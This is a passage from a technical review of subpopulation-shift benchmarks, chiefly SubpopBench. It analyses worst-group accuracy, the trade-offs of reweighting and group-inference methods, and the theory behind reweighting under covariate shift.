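$$\text{association}=\frac{2I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},\qquad \text{evenness of }A=\frac{H(A)}{\log k_A},\qquad \text{evenness of }Y=\frac{H(Y)}{\log k_Y},$$

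where $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is entropy, and $k_A$ and $k_Y$ are the numbers of attribute values and classes. An evenness of 1 means that all values are equally common. The spurious-correlation collection of cats and dogs (450/50/50/450) has an association of 0.53, and the attribute-imbalance collection (450/50/450/50) has an attribute evenness of 0.47. For attribute generalisation there is only a yes or no: either the test data contain a group that is absent from training, or they don't.

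Yang and colleagues place each dataset under its dominant shift. Six datasets have only one shift marked, so their placement is clear. The table below places the others according to the measures and what each dataset was designed to test. Some of these placements require judgement, because mutual information and entropy are not on a common scale.

| Dominant shift | Dataset | Task (attribute) | Other shifts marked | Association | Attribute evenness | Class evenness |
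|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Both imbalances | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Spurious correlation | CelebA | Blond or not (gender) | Class imbalance | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Spurious correlation | MetaShift | Cat or dog | None | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Class imbalance | CheXpert | Disease in X-ray (race and gender) | Attribute imbalance | <0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
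| Class imbalance | MIMICNotes | Death, from clinical notes (gender) | None | <0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Class imbalance | CXRMultisite | Pneumonia in X-ray (hospital) | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Attribute or class imbalance | CivilComments | Toxic comment (identity mentioned) | – | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Attribute imbalance | MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences (negation) | None | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
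| Attribute imbalance | MIMIC-CXR | Disease in X-ray (race and gender) | None | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Attribute generalisation | NICO++ | 60 kinds of object (context) | Both imbalances | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Attribute generalisation | ImageNetBG | 9 kinds of object | None | – | – | 1 |
| Attribute generalisation | Living17 | 17 kinds of living thing (subclass) | None | – | – | 1 |

The two clear cases of attribute imbalance, MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, differ in how unevenly the attribute is spread. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, only about 7% of the training examples contain a negation word. In MIMIC-CXR, the attribute is spread more evenly than in Waterbirds, and the dataset counts as attribute imbalance mainly because its other shifts are weaker still. MultiNLI also has a spurious correlation, since negation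 is disproportionately common in contradictions, and researchers often use the dataset to study that kind of shift. Its association score is low partly because negation is rare. An attribute that seldom occurs cannot carry much information about the class on average, even if it is a strong clue when it does occur.

### Results without attribute labels

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in this setting. "Median change" is the median difference from ERM across the 15 alternatives, and the last column counts the alternatives that beat ERM by any margin. For MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17, the paper's summary and detailed results disagree (for ERM on MIMICNotes, the two figures are 80.4 and 24.2), and the table uses the detailed results.

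| Dataset | ERM | Best alternative | Gain of the best | Median change | Better than ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 89.0 (DFR) | +19.9 | +5.0 | 15 of 15 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 74.1 (ReSample) | +16.5 | +9.3 | 11 of 15 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 85.1 (ReWeightCRT) | +3.0 | +0.5 | 10 of 15 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 75.8 (DFR) | +34.1 | +32.0 | 12 of 15 |
| MIMICNotes | 24.2 | 73.1 (BSoftmax, CRT) | +48.9 | +39.7 | 11 of 15 |
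| CXRMultisite | 0.0 | 5.4 (LfF) | +5.4 | 0.0 | 7 of 15 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 68.6 (SqrtReWeight) | +5.4 | −1.3 | 6 of 15 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 66.8 (Mixup, ReSample) | +0.4 | −2.3 | 2 of 15 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 68.7 (focal loss) | +0.1 | −1.1 | 1 of 15 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 38.0 (DFR) | +3.0 | −3.9 | 2 of 15 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 78.2 (CRT) | +1.4 | 0.0 | 5 of 15 |
| Living17 | 5.7 | 9.3 (ReWeightCRT) | +3.6 | +0.3 | 8 of 15 |

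(ReSample is resampling by class, and ReWeightCRT is a version of CRT that weights the classes instead of resampling them.)

Yang and colleagues report clear gains only under spurious correlation and class imbalance. The best scores broadly fit that pattern, although MetaShift and CXRMultisite match it poorly. Class balance separates the large gains from the small ones at least as well. The median alternative gained five points or more on four datasets, and in all four the rarer class makes up less than a quarter of the training data. On the six datasets with nearly equal classes, the median change was between −3.9 and +0.5 points.

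On MetaShift, where spurious correlation is the only marked shift and the classes are almost balanced, the median alternative gained half a point. A small gain makes sense because most of the methods in this setting know the classes but not the attributes, and balancing the classes corrects almost nothing in MetaShift. It can do a lot for CelebA, where only 15% of the training faces are blond and the smallest group, blond men, belongs to that rare class.

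Methods that try to find the neglected examples without group labels mostly didn't fill the gap. JTT gained 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 0.5 on MetaShift but lost 9.3 on CelebA. LfF gained 5.9 on Waterbirds but lost 4.6 on CelebA and 9.8 on MetaShift.

### What the large gains consist of

On CheXpert, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.1%. The AUROC was almost the same for ERM (85.4) and DFR (86.0). AUROC measures how often a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold used to separate the classes. A model can therefore gain 34 points on its worst group mainly by shifting that threshold to predict the rare class more often, with almost no improvement in telling ill patients from healthy ones. Similarly, on MIMICNotes, balanced softmax raised worst-group accuracy from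 24.2% to 73.1%, while the AUROC rose only from 85.2 to 85.4.

That kind of gain is useful when errors on the rare class matter most, but it comes with lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. On CheXpert, DFR reduced the lower of the two classes' precisions from 42.3% to 28.6%. The same gain isn't available on a dataset with balanced classes, because the line between the classes is already roughly where it should be.

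DFR's improvement on Waterbirds is different because the model did become better at separating the birds. The AUROC rose from 91.0 to 96.8 and average accuracy from 84.1% to 92.2%. But DFR probably benefited from balanced groups, even though its result is labelled "attributes unknown". It fits its last layer to validation data, and Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds validation set with each kind of bird spread equally over land and water. Balancing the classes in that set therefore also balances the groups, without using attribute labels. CRT, which retrains the last layer on class-balanced training data, reached only 76.3%. The next-best method after DFR was Mixup, at 77.5%. ERM's score also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so a low baseline may account for part of the median gain.

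CXRMultisite contains a strong shortcut that remains when methods correct only the class sizes. The dataset combines X-rays from two sources, with 90% of the pneumonia patients coming from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy patients from CheXpert. Under 2% of patients have pneumonia, and ERM never predicts it, which gives 98.3% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy.

Reweighting by class raised the average of the two class accuracies from 50% to 90.3%, but the adjusted accuracy was 50.5% and the worst-group accuracy 0.3%. These are almost exactly the scores of a model that bases its predictions on the hospital and ignores the lungs. Such a model would correctly classify 90% of the patients in each class, but misclassify every pneumonia patient from the "healthy" hospital and every healthy patient from the other one. Balanced softmax, DFR and GroupDRO had nearly the same scores. LfF had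 the highest worst-group accuracy, 5.4%, but its average accuracy was only 9.9%.

### Little or nothing under attribute imbalance

On MultiNLI, only Mixup and resampling by class beat ERM, each by 0.4 points. CRT scored 1.0 point below ERM, GroupDRO 2.3 below and DFR 2.6 below. CVaR-DRO scored 48.2%, compared with 66.4% for ERM. On MIMIC-CXR, only focal loss beat ERM, by 0.1 points, and it doesn't adjust for group or class sizes. Thirteen of the 15 alternatives were within 2.1 points of ERM, while JTT scored 3.7 points below it and LfF 6.4 below.

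Worst-group accuracy can fluctuate when the worst group is small, so adjusted accuracy, which is steadier, offers a check. The best alternative improved adjusted accuracy by only 0.7 points on MultiNLI (from 79.4% to 80.1%) and 0.3 points on MIMIC-CXR (from 77.3% to 77.6%), compared with 8.1 points on Waterbirds and 9.3 on CheXpert. The typical group on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR therefore did not improve substantially either.

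CivilComments is a partial exception. Models have to recognise toxic internet comments, and the attribute is which of eight identities a comment mentions, such as "female", "Muslim" or "Black". The three most successful methods were SqrtReWeight, which gained 5.4 points, CRT (4.6) and CBLoss (4.1). But fewer than a fifth of the comments are toxic, so the classes are imbalanced too, and all three methods adjust for class sizes. Their gains are therefore weak evidence that any method works against attribute imbalance itself.

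Full reweighting by class, however, lost 3.9 points, although it uses the same idea as SqrtReWeight with larger weights. It raised the average of the two class accuracies from 79.4% to 81.3%, but average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.6% and the lower of the two precisions fell from 57.6% to 47.6%. The model probably began to flag many harmless comments as toxic, especially comments that mentioned certain identities. A different group would then have become the one with the lowest accuracy.

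Attribute labels in training can still help the rare groups. GroupDRO, which used them, gained several points on both MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR. The null result here is for methods that train without these labels.

### Little or nothing under attribute generalisation

NICO++ has the widest gap between average and worst-group accuracy among these three datasets. ERM classifies 85.3% of all test images correctly but only 35.0% in its worst pairing of object and context. DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 38.0% and balanced softmax raised it to 35.6%. The other 13 alternatives did worse than ERM, and reweighting by class scored 10 points lower. DFR's gain came with a drop in adjusted accuracy from 84.9% to 82.4%. DFR also had an advantage over the other methods because it trains its last layer on the validation set, which includes the pairings missing from the training set.

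On ImageNetBG, CRT gained the most, at 1.4 points. ReWeight, SqrtReWeight and CBLoss tie with ERM there by construction. DFR lost 2.4 points, CVaR-DRO 2.0 and LfF 6.7. The largest gains in adjusted accuracy were 0.7 points on ImageNetBG and 0.5 on NICO++. Living17 provides little evidence either way, because the best alternative to ERM raised worst-class accuracy from 5.7% to 9.3% in networks that classify fewer than a third of all the test images correctly.

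### The best of 15 is a flattering figure

The "gain of the best" column shows how well one could do by trying 15 methods and choosing among them with the test set, which no developer can do in practice. If all 15 were exactly as good as ERM, and their measured scores varied independently around its true accuracy with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them would still appear 1.7 points better on average. The gains on MultiNLI, MIMIC-CXR and ImageNetBG are all smaller than that. The 34-point gain on CheXpert is too large to explain this way, and the median method there gained almost as much as the best one.

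The best method also changes from dataset to dataset. Someone who must choose one method in advance might pick DFR, which has the highest average over the 12 datasets in the paper's summary, 66.2% compared with 59.9% for ERM. More than nine-tenths of that lead comes from Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. On MultiNLI, MIMIC-CXR and ImageNetBG, DFR scored 1.5 to 2.6 points lower than ERM. CRT has almost the same average as DFR and is safer, because it lost only 1.0 point to ERM on MultiNLI, 0.5 on MIMIC-CXR and 1.7 on NICO++, and gained on the other nine datasets.

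The median is biased in the opposite direction. It gives LfF, LDAM and CVaR-DRO the same weight as the methods a well-informed developer would try first, and these three did badly on several datasets (LDAM lost 34.8 points on CivilComments). For attribute imbalance, the choice of summary makes little difference, since the best, the median and the most sensible single choice are all within about three points of ERM.

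### Has the pattern held since 2023?

Yang and colleagues now list 13 datasets on the benchmark's project page, one more than in the paper, but the findings they highlight there are still those of 2023. Shen and Zhao object that the benchmark does not quantify the differences between methods statistically. This criticism is fair where methods differ by a point or less, and it applies much more to the ranking of methods on MIMIC-CXR than to the contrast between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Shen and Zhao also report that their importance-sampling method outperforms earlier ones on three datasets. This result does not change the pattern, because the assumptions behind their weights suit spurious correlation but not attribute imbalance or attribute generalisation.

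SubpopBench covers methods published up to 2022, not newer ones such as ProME or the extension of GroupDRO by Jo and colleagues. Gains by these newer methods on Waterbirds-style data would not be a reason to expect gains on MultiNLI or NICO++.

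## What changes when attribute labels are available?

With attribute labels in the training data, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 66.8% to 76.0% on MultiNLI, and from 68.9% to 74.4% on MIMIC-CXR. Without labels, no method gained more than 0.4 points on either dataset. The methods therefore gain little under attribute imbalance partly because they lack these labels. But the results with labels are best cases, and on MIMIC-CXR the worst group gained partly at the expense of the others.

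### Group methods without attribute labels

Without attribute labels, group methods use the classes as groups. In the attribute-imbalance collection (450/50/450/50), the classes are the same size, so every class weight is 1 and reweighting becomes ERM.

GroupDRO has the same problem, although it sets its weights from losses instead of counts. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on indoor photographs and 1.0 on outdoor ones, for both animals. With attribute labels, GroupDRO would shift weight to the outdoor groups. Without them, the loss of each class is

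$$0.9\times0.2+0.1\times1.0=0.28,$$

and since cats and dogs have the same loss, the weights stay equal. The class losses can even count against the improvement that the developer wants. A change that cut the outdoor loss from 1.0 to 0.6 and raised the indoor loss from 0.2 to 0.25 would be a large gain for the worst group, but it would raise the loss of each class to $0.9\times0.25+0.1\times0.6=0.285$.

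The same arithmetic affects the choice between trained models. A model that is right on 95% of indoor photographs and 75% of outdoor ones has an accuracy of 93% in each class. A second model that is right on 93% of indoor photographs and 90% of outdoor ones has an accuracy of 92.7% in each class. A developer who selects by worst-class accuracy would pick the first model, although its worst-group accuracy is 15 points lower than the second's.

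This collapse is why ReWeight, SqrtReWeight and CBLoss tie exactly with ERM on ImageNetBG and Living17. MultiNLI is a similar case, because the shares of its three classes differ by only about 0.001, which puts the class weights within about 0.3% of 1. ReWeight, SqrtReWeight, CBLoss and balanced softmax therefore minimise almost the same loss as ERM, yet they score between 63.6% and 64.2% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ERM. Such small differences in weight are unlikely to explain a gap of two points, which more likely comes from random variation and the choice of hyperparameters. The gap therefore gives a rough idea of how large a gain on MultiNLI has to be before it is evidence that a method helps.

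### Gains with labels in training

The table gives worst-group accuracy in the three settings that Yang and colleagues tested. When only the validation data have attribute labels, the labels serve only to choose between models.

| Dataset | Method | No labels | Validation only | Training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.4 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 64.1 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
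| MIMIC-CXR | ERM | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | GroupDRO | 67.4 | 67.4 | 74.4 |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| CivilComments | GroupDRO | 61.5 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| CivilComments | LISA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| NICO++ | ERM | 35.0 | 40.0 | 37.6 |
| NICO++ | GroupDRO | 31.1 | 31.1 | 37.8 |

On MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, the methods made large gains only when they could use attribute labels in training. When only the validation data had labels, GroupDRO still did no better than ERM, and the best alternatives beat ERM by only 0.1 points (LDAM, on MultiNLI) and 0.6 points (CRT, on MIMIC-CXR).

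On CivilComments, by contrast, validation labels alone raised class reweighting from 59.3% to 69.9% and balanced softmax from 58.3% to 69.4%, although neither method used attributes in training. Both methods could already produce much better models, but worst-class accuracy was a poor criterion for selecting them. Yang and colleagues conclude that validation labels may be unnecessary because methods lose less than two points on average without them, but several methods lose more than ten points on CivilComments. Using labels in training as well brought a further gain, mainly for LISA, which could again choose its pairs by attribute.

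The last column overstates the methods' performance because Yang and colleagues chose those models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set. ImageNetBG suggests how large this effect can be. It has no attribute labels, so only the selection rule changes between settings, and ERM's score rises from 76.8% to 81.0%. The effect may be unusually large there because only the test images have substituted backgrounds.

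ERM benefits from the same rule, so part of the advantage cancels in comparisons between methods. It does not cancel on MultiNLI, where ERM scored 66.8% when chosen on test data but 69.5% when chosen on validation data. Choosing on test data should give the higher score, but the choice rests on a single search, and a run that scored well by chance may not do so again with new random seeds. Measured against the higher ERM score, GroupDRO's gain on MultiNLI is 6.5 points instead of 9.2, which is still well above the noise. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), which proposes a newer method, lists similar figures for GroupDRO with labels: 77.7% on MultiNLI and 70.0% on CivilComments.

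The gain on MultiNLI may come as much from spurious correlation as from attribute imbalance. Roughly 14,400 of the training examples contain a negation word. If negation were unrelated to the class, each of the three groups with negation would have about 4,800 examples, but the smallest has 1,521. Group labels let GroupDRO counteract the association between negation and class as well as the rarity of negation. In MIMIC-CXR, the attribute is less strongly associated with the class, so the 5.5-point gain there is better evidence about attribute imbalance.

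Labels help much less with attribute generalisation. GroupDRO cannot reweight class-attribute pairings that are missing from the training data, and on NICO++ it scored 37.8%, compared with 37.6% for ERM. CRT scored highest with labels, at 43.3%, but this is only 3.3 points above the 40.0% that ERM reached when the model was chosen on validation data.

Even that difference may amount to very few images. Yang and colleagues planned 50 test images for each pairing, but without labels CRT scored 33.3% with all three seeds. No whole number of correct predictions out of 50 gives that score, so the worst pairing in those runs must have had fewer images.

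### Better learning or redistribution?

A model can raise its worst-group accuracy by getting better at the task, or by making fewer errors on one group and more on others. The next table compares several methods trained with attribute labels. With these labels, ReSample, ReWeight and CRT balance groups instead of classes.

| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Average accuracy | AUROC |
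|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.8 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 93.6 |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 76.0 | 80.8 | 81.1 | 93.7 |
| MultiNLI | LISA | 73.3 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 92.7 |
| MultiNLI | ReSample | 72.3 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 90.9 |
| MultiNLI | CRT | 70.7 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 93.9 |
| MultiNLI | ReWeight | 68.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 93.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | ERM | 68.9 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 85.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | GroupDRO | 74.4 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 83.7 |
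| MIMIC-CXR | ReSample | 71.9 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 85.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | ReWeight | 71.6 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 85.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CRT | 71.0 | 77.7 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | LISA | 70.4 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| CivilComments | LISA | 73.7 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 89.1 |
| CivilComments | ReSample | 73.3 | 79.2 | 82.2 | 89.3 |
| CivilComments | ReWeight | 72.5 | 79.1 | 82.5 | 89.5 |
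| CivilComments | CRT | 71.1 | 78.6 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| CivilComments | GroupDRO | 70.6 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 88.8 |

If the worst of $|G|$ groups improved by $\Delta$ points and the others stayed the same, adjusted accuracy would rise by $\Delta/|G|$. A smaller rise means that the other groups lost accuracy on average.

On MIMIC-CXR, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points but lowered adjusted accuracy, the mean over the 12 groups, by 0.5. That is a loss of 6 points summed over the groups. The group that was worst under ERM gained at least 5.5 points, so the other 11 together lost at least 11.5, or about one point each on average. Most of the gain was therefore accuracy redistributed from the other groups. The groups did become much more equal, as the gap between the mean and the worst group shrank from 8.3 points to 2.3.

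AUROC also fell on MIMIC-CXR, from 85.2 to 83.7, which suggests that GroupDRO did not make the model better at separating healthy patients from ill ones. But the drop doesn't prove that the model became worse at this within each kind of patient, because AUROC here compares all patients at once. It can fall if the model raises its scores for one kind of patient and lowers them for another, even if the ranking within each kind stays the same.

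The results on MultiNLI look better. Worst-group accuracy rose by 9.2 points. With six groups, that gain alone would raise adjusted accuracy by 1.5 points, but the actual rise was 1.1, so the other five groups lost about half a point each on average. Average accuracy rose slightly. The nearly constant AUROC is weak evidence here, because so few examples contain negation that even a large improvement on them would barely change it.

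On CivilComments, LISA raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points and adjusted accuracy by 1.0. If only the worst of the 16 groups had improved, adjusted accuracy would have risen by 0.6, so the other groups gained a little on balance. But average accuracy fell by 2.7 points, and the lower of the two precisions dropped from 57.8% to 51.1%. Most comments are harmless, but adjusted accuracy gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight. The model probably catches more toxic comments by flagging more harmless ones, a similar trade-off to the one that produced the large gains on CheXpert.

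Some smaller gains came with almost no loss of average accuracy. On MIMIC-CXR, resampling by group raised worst-group accuracy by 3.0 points and adjusted accuracy by 0.4, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1. Compared with resampling, GroupDRO was 2.5 points higher on worst-group accuracy, but 0.9 points lower on adjusted accuracy and 1.2 points lower on average accuracy. CRT did better than ERM on every measure in the table for both MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR. DFR gained only 1.7 points on MultiNLI and nothing on MIMIC-CXR.

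Redistribution is consistent with the minimax objective, which depends only on performance in the worst group. A hospital might reasonably accept one more error per hundred patients in most groups to avoid five or six in the group that its model serves worst. However, Yang and colleagues warn that lower overall performance can also do harm. A developer who sees only the worst-group figure can't tell how much performance the other groups have lost.

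### Methods that guess the groups

JTT, LfF and CVaR-DRO do not need attribute labels for training because they identify neglected examples automatically. Without attribute labels in training or validation, all three scored 0.3 to 21 points below ERM on the attribute-imbalance datasets (MultiNLI, CivilComments and MIMIC-CXR). Selecting models with attribute-labelled validation data helped CVaR-DRO and JTT on CivilComments, where they reached 68.7% and 64.3%, but all three methods remained below ERM on the other two datasets.

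The weakness is in the signal they use. JTT treats the errors of a first model as a stand-in for the rare groups, and the share of a group in that error set is

$$\text{share of errors}=\alpha_g\,\frac{e_g}{\bar e},$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the training data, $e_g$ its error rate and $\bar e$ the overall error rate. The smallest group in MultiNLI is 0.74% of the training data. Suppose that it is also the worst group, and that the first model makes errors in training at the same rates as ERM does at test. The error rates are then 33.6% for the group and 19.0% overall, so the group makes up 1.3% of the error set. Even if the model misclassified every example in the group, the share would be under 4%. Equal weight for six groups would require 17%.

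Most of the extra weight therefore goes to difficult examples from common groups, however strongly JTT upweights its error set. CVaR-DRO also focuses on examples with high losses. On MIMIC-CXR, ERM misclassifies 22% of all test images, so if the training error rate is similar, the 10% of examples with the highest loss could all be hard cases from large groups.

LfF needs a misleading feature, which pure attribute imbalance lacks. In MultiNLI, negation is somewhat associated with contradiction, but LfF still scored 9.1 points below ERM. A misleading feature that rarely occurs may be too weak a signal for the biased network to learn.

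Wang and colleagues designed ProME for examples that conflict with a shortcut. They prove that a low margin marks these examples if the features for the class and the shortcut are sufficiently distinct. The effect on the method is easiest to see if the ranking is perfect, so that the 100 photographs from the small groups have the lowest margins.

Under the spurious correlation, the setting then matches the animal in all 500 photographs in ProME's high-margin half, but in only 400 of the 500 in the low-margin half. An invariance penalty can detect this difference in the strength of the correlation. Under attribute imbalance, cats and dogs are equally common in every setting in both halves, so setting and animal are uncorrelated in each half, and the penalty can respond only to differences in how difficult the halves are.

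Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the worst risk across the two halves. It applies to the true groups only if each group's distribution is close to that of one half in total variation distance. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Outdoor cats make up at most 50 of the 500 photographs in a half, so the distance between their distribution and that of the half is at least 0.9. The distance is just as large under the spurious correlation. The bound therefore guarantees little in either case, and the evidence for ProME comes from its experiments.

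Wang and colleagues tested ProME on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a set of coloured digits. Three of these are standard tests of spurious correlation, and CivilComments also has unequal classes. ProME reached an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Its gains come partly from the attribute labels in its validation data.

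Other methods look for groups in clusters of features, in a model's confidence or in disagreements between models. Clustering doesn't require the rare group to have a high loss, so it might work for a rare attribute that stands out in the features. But photographs of cats also cluster by coat colour, pose and lighting, and the class labels don't show which of these divisions will matter at test time. Wang and colleagues note that learning invariant predictors when the environments aren't given requires either additional information or an assumption built into the method.

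*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* uses several prototypes, or typical feature vectors, for each class to capture hidden subpopulations. In principle, one prototype could represent outdoor cats even if the model makes few errors on them, but the features would still have to separate outdoor cats from indoor ones. Even with these prototypes, the method performed better when the validation data had group labels.

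### A few labels instead of none

Developers can sometimes label groups in only part of the training data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) combines a small set of examples with group labels and a larger set without them. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. A method can use these estimates to give more weight to the examples without group labels that should reduce the loss on the labelled groups.

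This suits attribute imbalance better than guessing from errors. If the labelled set includes outdoor cats, the method can measure directly whether a training photograph helps with them, regardless of the photograph's loss or whether the setting is misleading. The estimate still depends on the labelled sample, and ten outdoor cats would be a poor guide to all the others. The reported advantage is also modest, with worst-group accuracy averaging 1.0 point higher than the best earlier method achieved with the same number of labels.

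## Why does reweighting help so little with a rare attribute?

Reweighting by group corrects a model that has learned to favour one class in a particular setting. A rare attribute that is unrelated to the class creates no such bias, so the weights have nothing to correct. They also make the model depend more heavily on a few examples. In the attribute-imbalance collection (450/50/450/50), group weights can make estimates from 1,000 photographs only as precise as estimates from 360. Large networks that fit every training example hardly respond to weights, but that happens under every kind of shift, so it can't explain why reweighting helps under some shifts and not others.

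### The best predictions stay the same

Take an outdoor photograph that is slightly blurred, so that 80% of the outdoor animals that look like this are cats. If a model gives "cat" a probability of $q$, its expected cross-entropy loss on such photographs is

$$-w\,[\,0.8\log q+0.2\log(1-q)\,],$$

where $w$ is the weight. Outdoor photographs have a weight of 5 in this collection, but $w$ multiplies the whole expression, so the minimum is at $q=0.8$ for any positive weight. In general, if the weight $w(x,y)$ depends on the input and the class, the best prediction is

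$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{w(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}w(x,y')\,p(y'\mid x)}.$$

Weights that are equal for cats and dogs in the same setting cancel.

The spurious-correlation collection (450/50/50/450) has the same two weights, 5 and 0.56, but here they differ between classes with the same background, so outdoor cats get 5 and outdoor dogs get 0.56. If an outdoor photograph is too blurred to show which animal it contains, the unweighted model gives "cat" a probability of 0.1. Weighting raises this to $5\times0.1/(5\times0.1+0.56\times0.9)=0.5$, which is correct for a balanced test set.

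In a covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Pure attribute imbalance is a covariate shift if the photograph shows the setting, or if the setting is independent of the class given everything else in the photograph. Equal counts of cats and dogs are not enough to guarantee a covariate shift. Suppose a tight close-up could equally well be an indoor cat or an outdoor dog. The training data contain nine times as many indoor cats as outdoor dogs, so the best prediction in training is "cat" with probability 0.9. On a balanced test set the best probability is 0.5, so reweighting would help with that photograph.

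Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof for whole models and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira in 2000. For each input, the expected loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ exceeds the lowest possible loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p(y\mid x)$ and the model's prediction $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. This divergence is never negative and is zero when the two agree. The model is "well specified" if some $\theta^*$ matches $p(y\mid x)$ everywhere, and this $\theta^*$ then minimises the average loss under any weighting of the inputs.

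In Yang and colleagues' decomposition, too, an attribute affects the attribute term only if it depends on the class. The harm from a rare attribute must therefore come from a finite sample, a model too limited to match $p(y\mid x)$, or some dependence between attribute and class.

### What weighting does to a finite sample

Weights make an average noisier, because a few examples then determine most of it. The effective sample size measures this loss:

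$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(900\times0.556+100\times5)^2}{900\times0.556^2+100\times5^2}\approx\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2{,}778}=360.$$

Milder weights reduce the effective sample size less. With SqrtReWeight, the ratio would be three to one instead of nine to one, and the effective size would be 800. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest keeps only 200 photographs.

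Whether this loss of precision matters depends on how much the two settings have in common. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that the extra test loss of ordinary, unweighted training is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test data, which measure how much an average example reveals about the parameters. They also proved that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor if the model is well specified.

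The table applies this to the running example, for two extreme kinds of model. One uses the same $d$ parameters to tell cats from dogs in both settings, and the other has $d$ separate parameters for each setting. Each entry is the extra test loss multiplied by $n$, leaving out constants, under the assumption that indoor and outdoor photographs are equally informative. The last column uses the standard large-sample variance of a weighted estimate.

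| Model | Balanced training data | Imbalanced, no weights | Imbalanced, group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parameters for both settings | $d$ | $d$ | $2.78d$ |
| Separate parameters for each setting | $2d$ | $5.56d$ | $5.56d$ |

Group weights don't reduce the error, whether the settings share parameters or have separate ones. If they share parameters, the imbalance does no harm, because a photograph of an indoor cat is as informative about outdoor cats as a photograph of an outdoor cat. Group weights then nearly triple the error, by a factor of $1000/360$. If the parameters are separate, the imbalance itself nearly triples the error. Weights can't correct this because the outdoor parameters depend only on the 100 outdoor photographs, and multiplying the loss on all of them by 5 doesn't change which parameters fit them best.

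Real networks only partly fit this theory. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, but their theorem also requires a sample that is large compared with the number of parameters. They cite a proof by Ma and colleagues that unweighted training can be suboptimal for some flexible kernel methods. They also show that weighted training is optimal in some cases where the model is misspecified.

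Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, worked out how strong the weights should be when there is some bias to correct. They study a linear regression in which a rare and a common group differ only in their average outcome, by a gap $\Delta$, and the model does not know which group an example belongs to. If the rare group makes up a share $s$ of the training data and $t$ of the test data, the share of the total weight it should receive is

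$$p^*=\frac{t+\eta s}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{d+1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{s(1-s)\,\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $d$ the number of features. With 1,000 examples, 99 features, a noise variance of 1 and a gap of 1 between the groups, a group with a share of 10% in training and 50% at test should get 29% of the weight. With 10,000 examples, it should get 46%. As the gap between the groups shrinks to zero, the best share falls to 10%, which means no reweighting.

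Holstege and colleagues then replaced the usual weights with tuned ones in five methods, retraining only the last layer, on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The measure they tuned for improved significantly at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, but by more than one point in only five, and by at most 5.6 points. Improvements were larger on Waterbirds, which has much smaller groups, than on CelebA and MultiNLI. Badly chosen weights therefore seem to be only a small part of the problem on MultiNLI.

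### When one rule has to serve both settings

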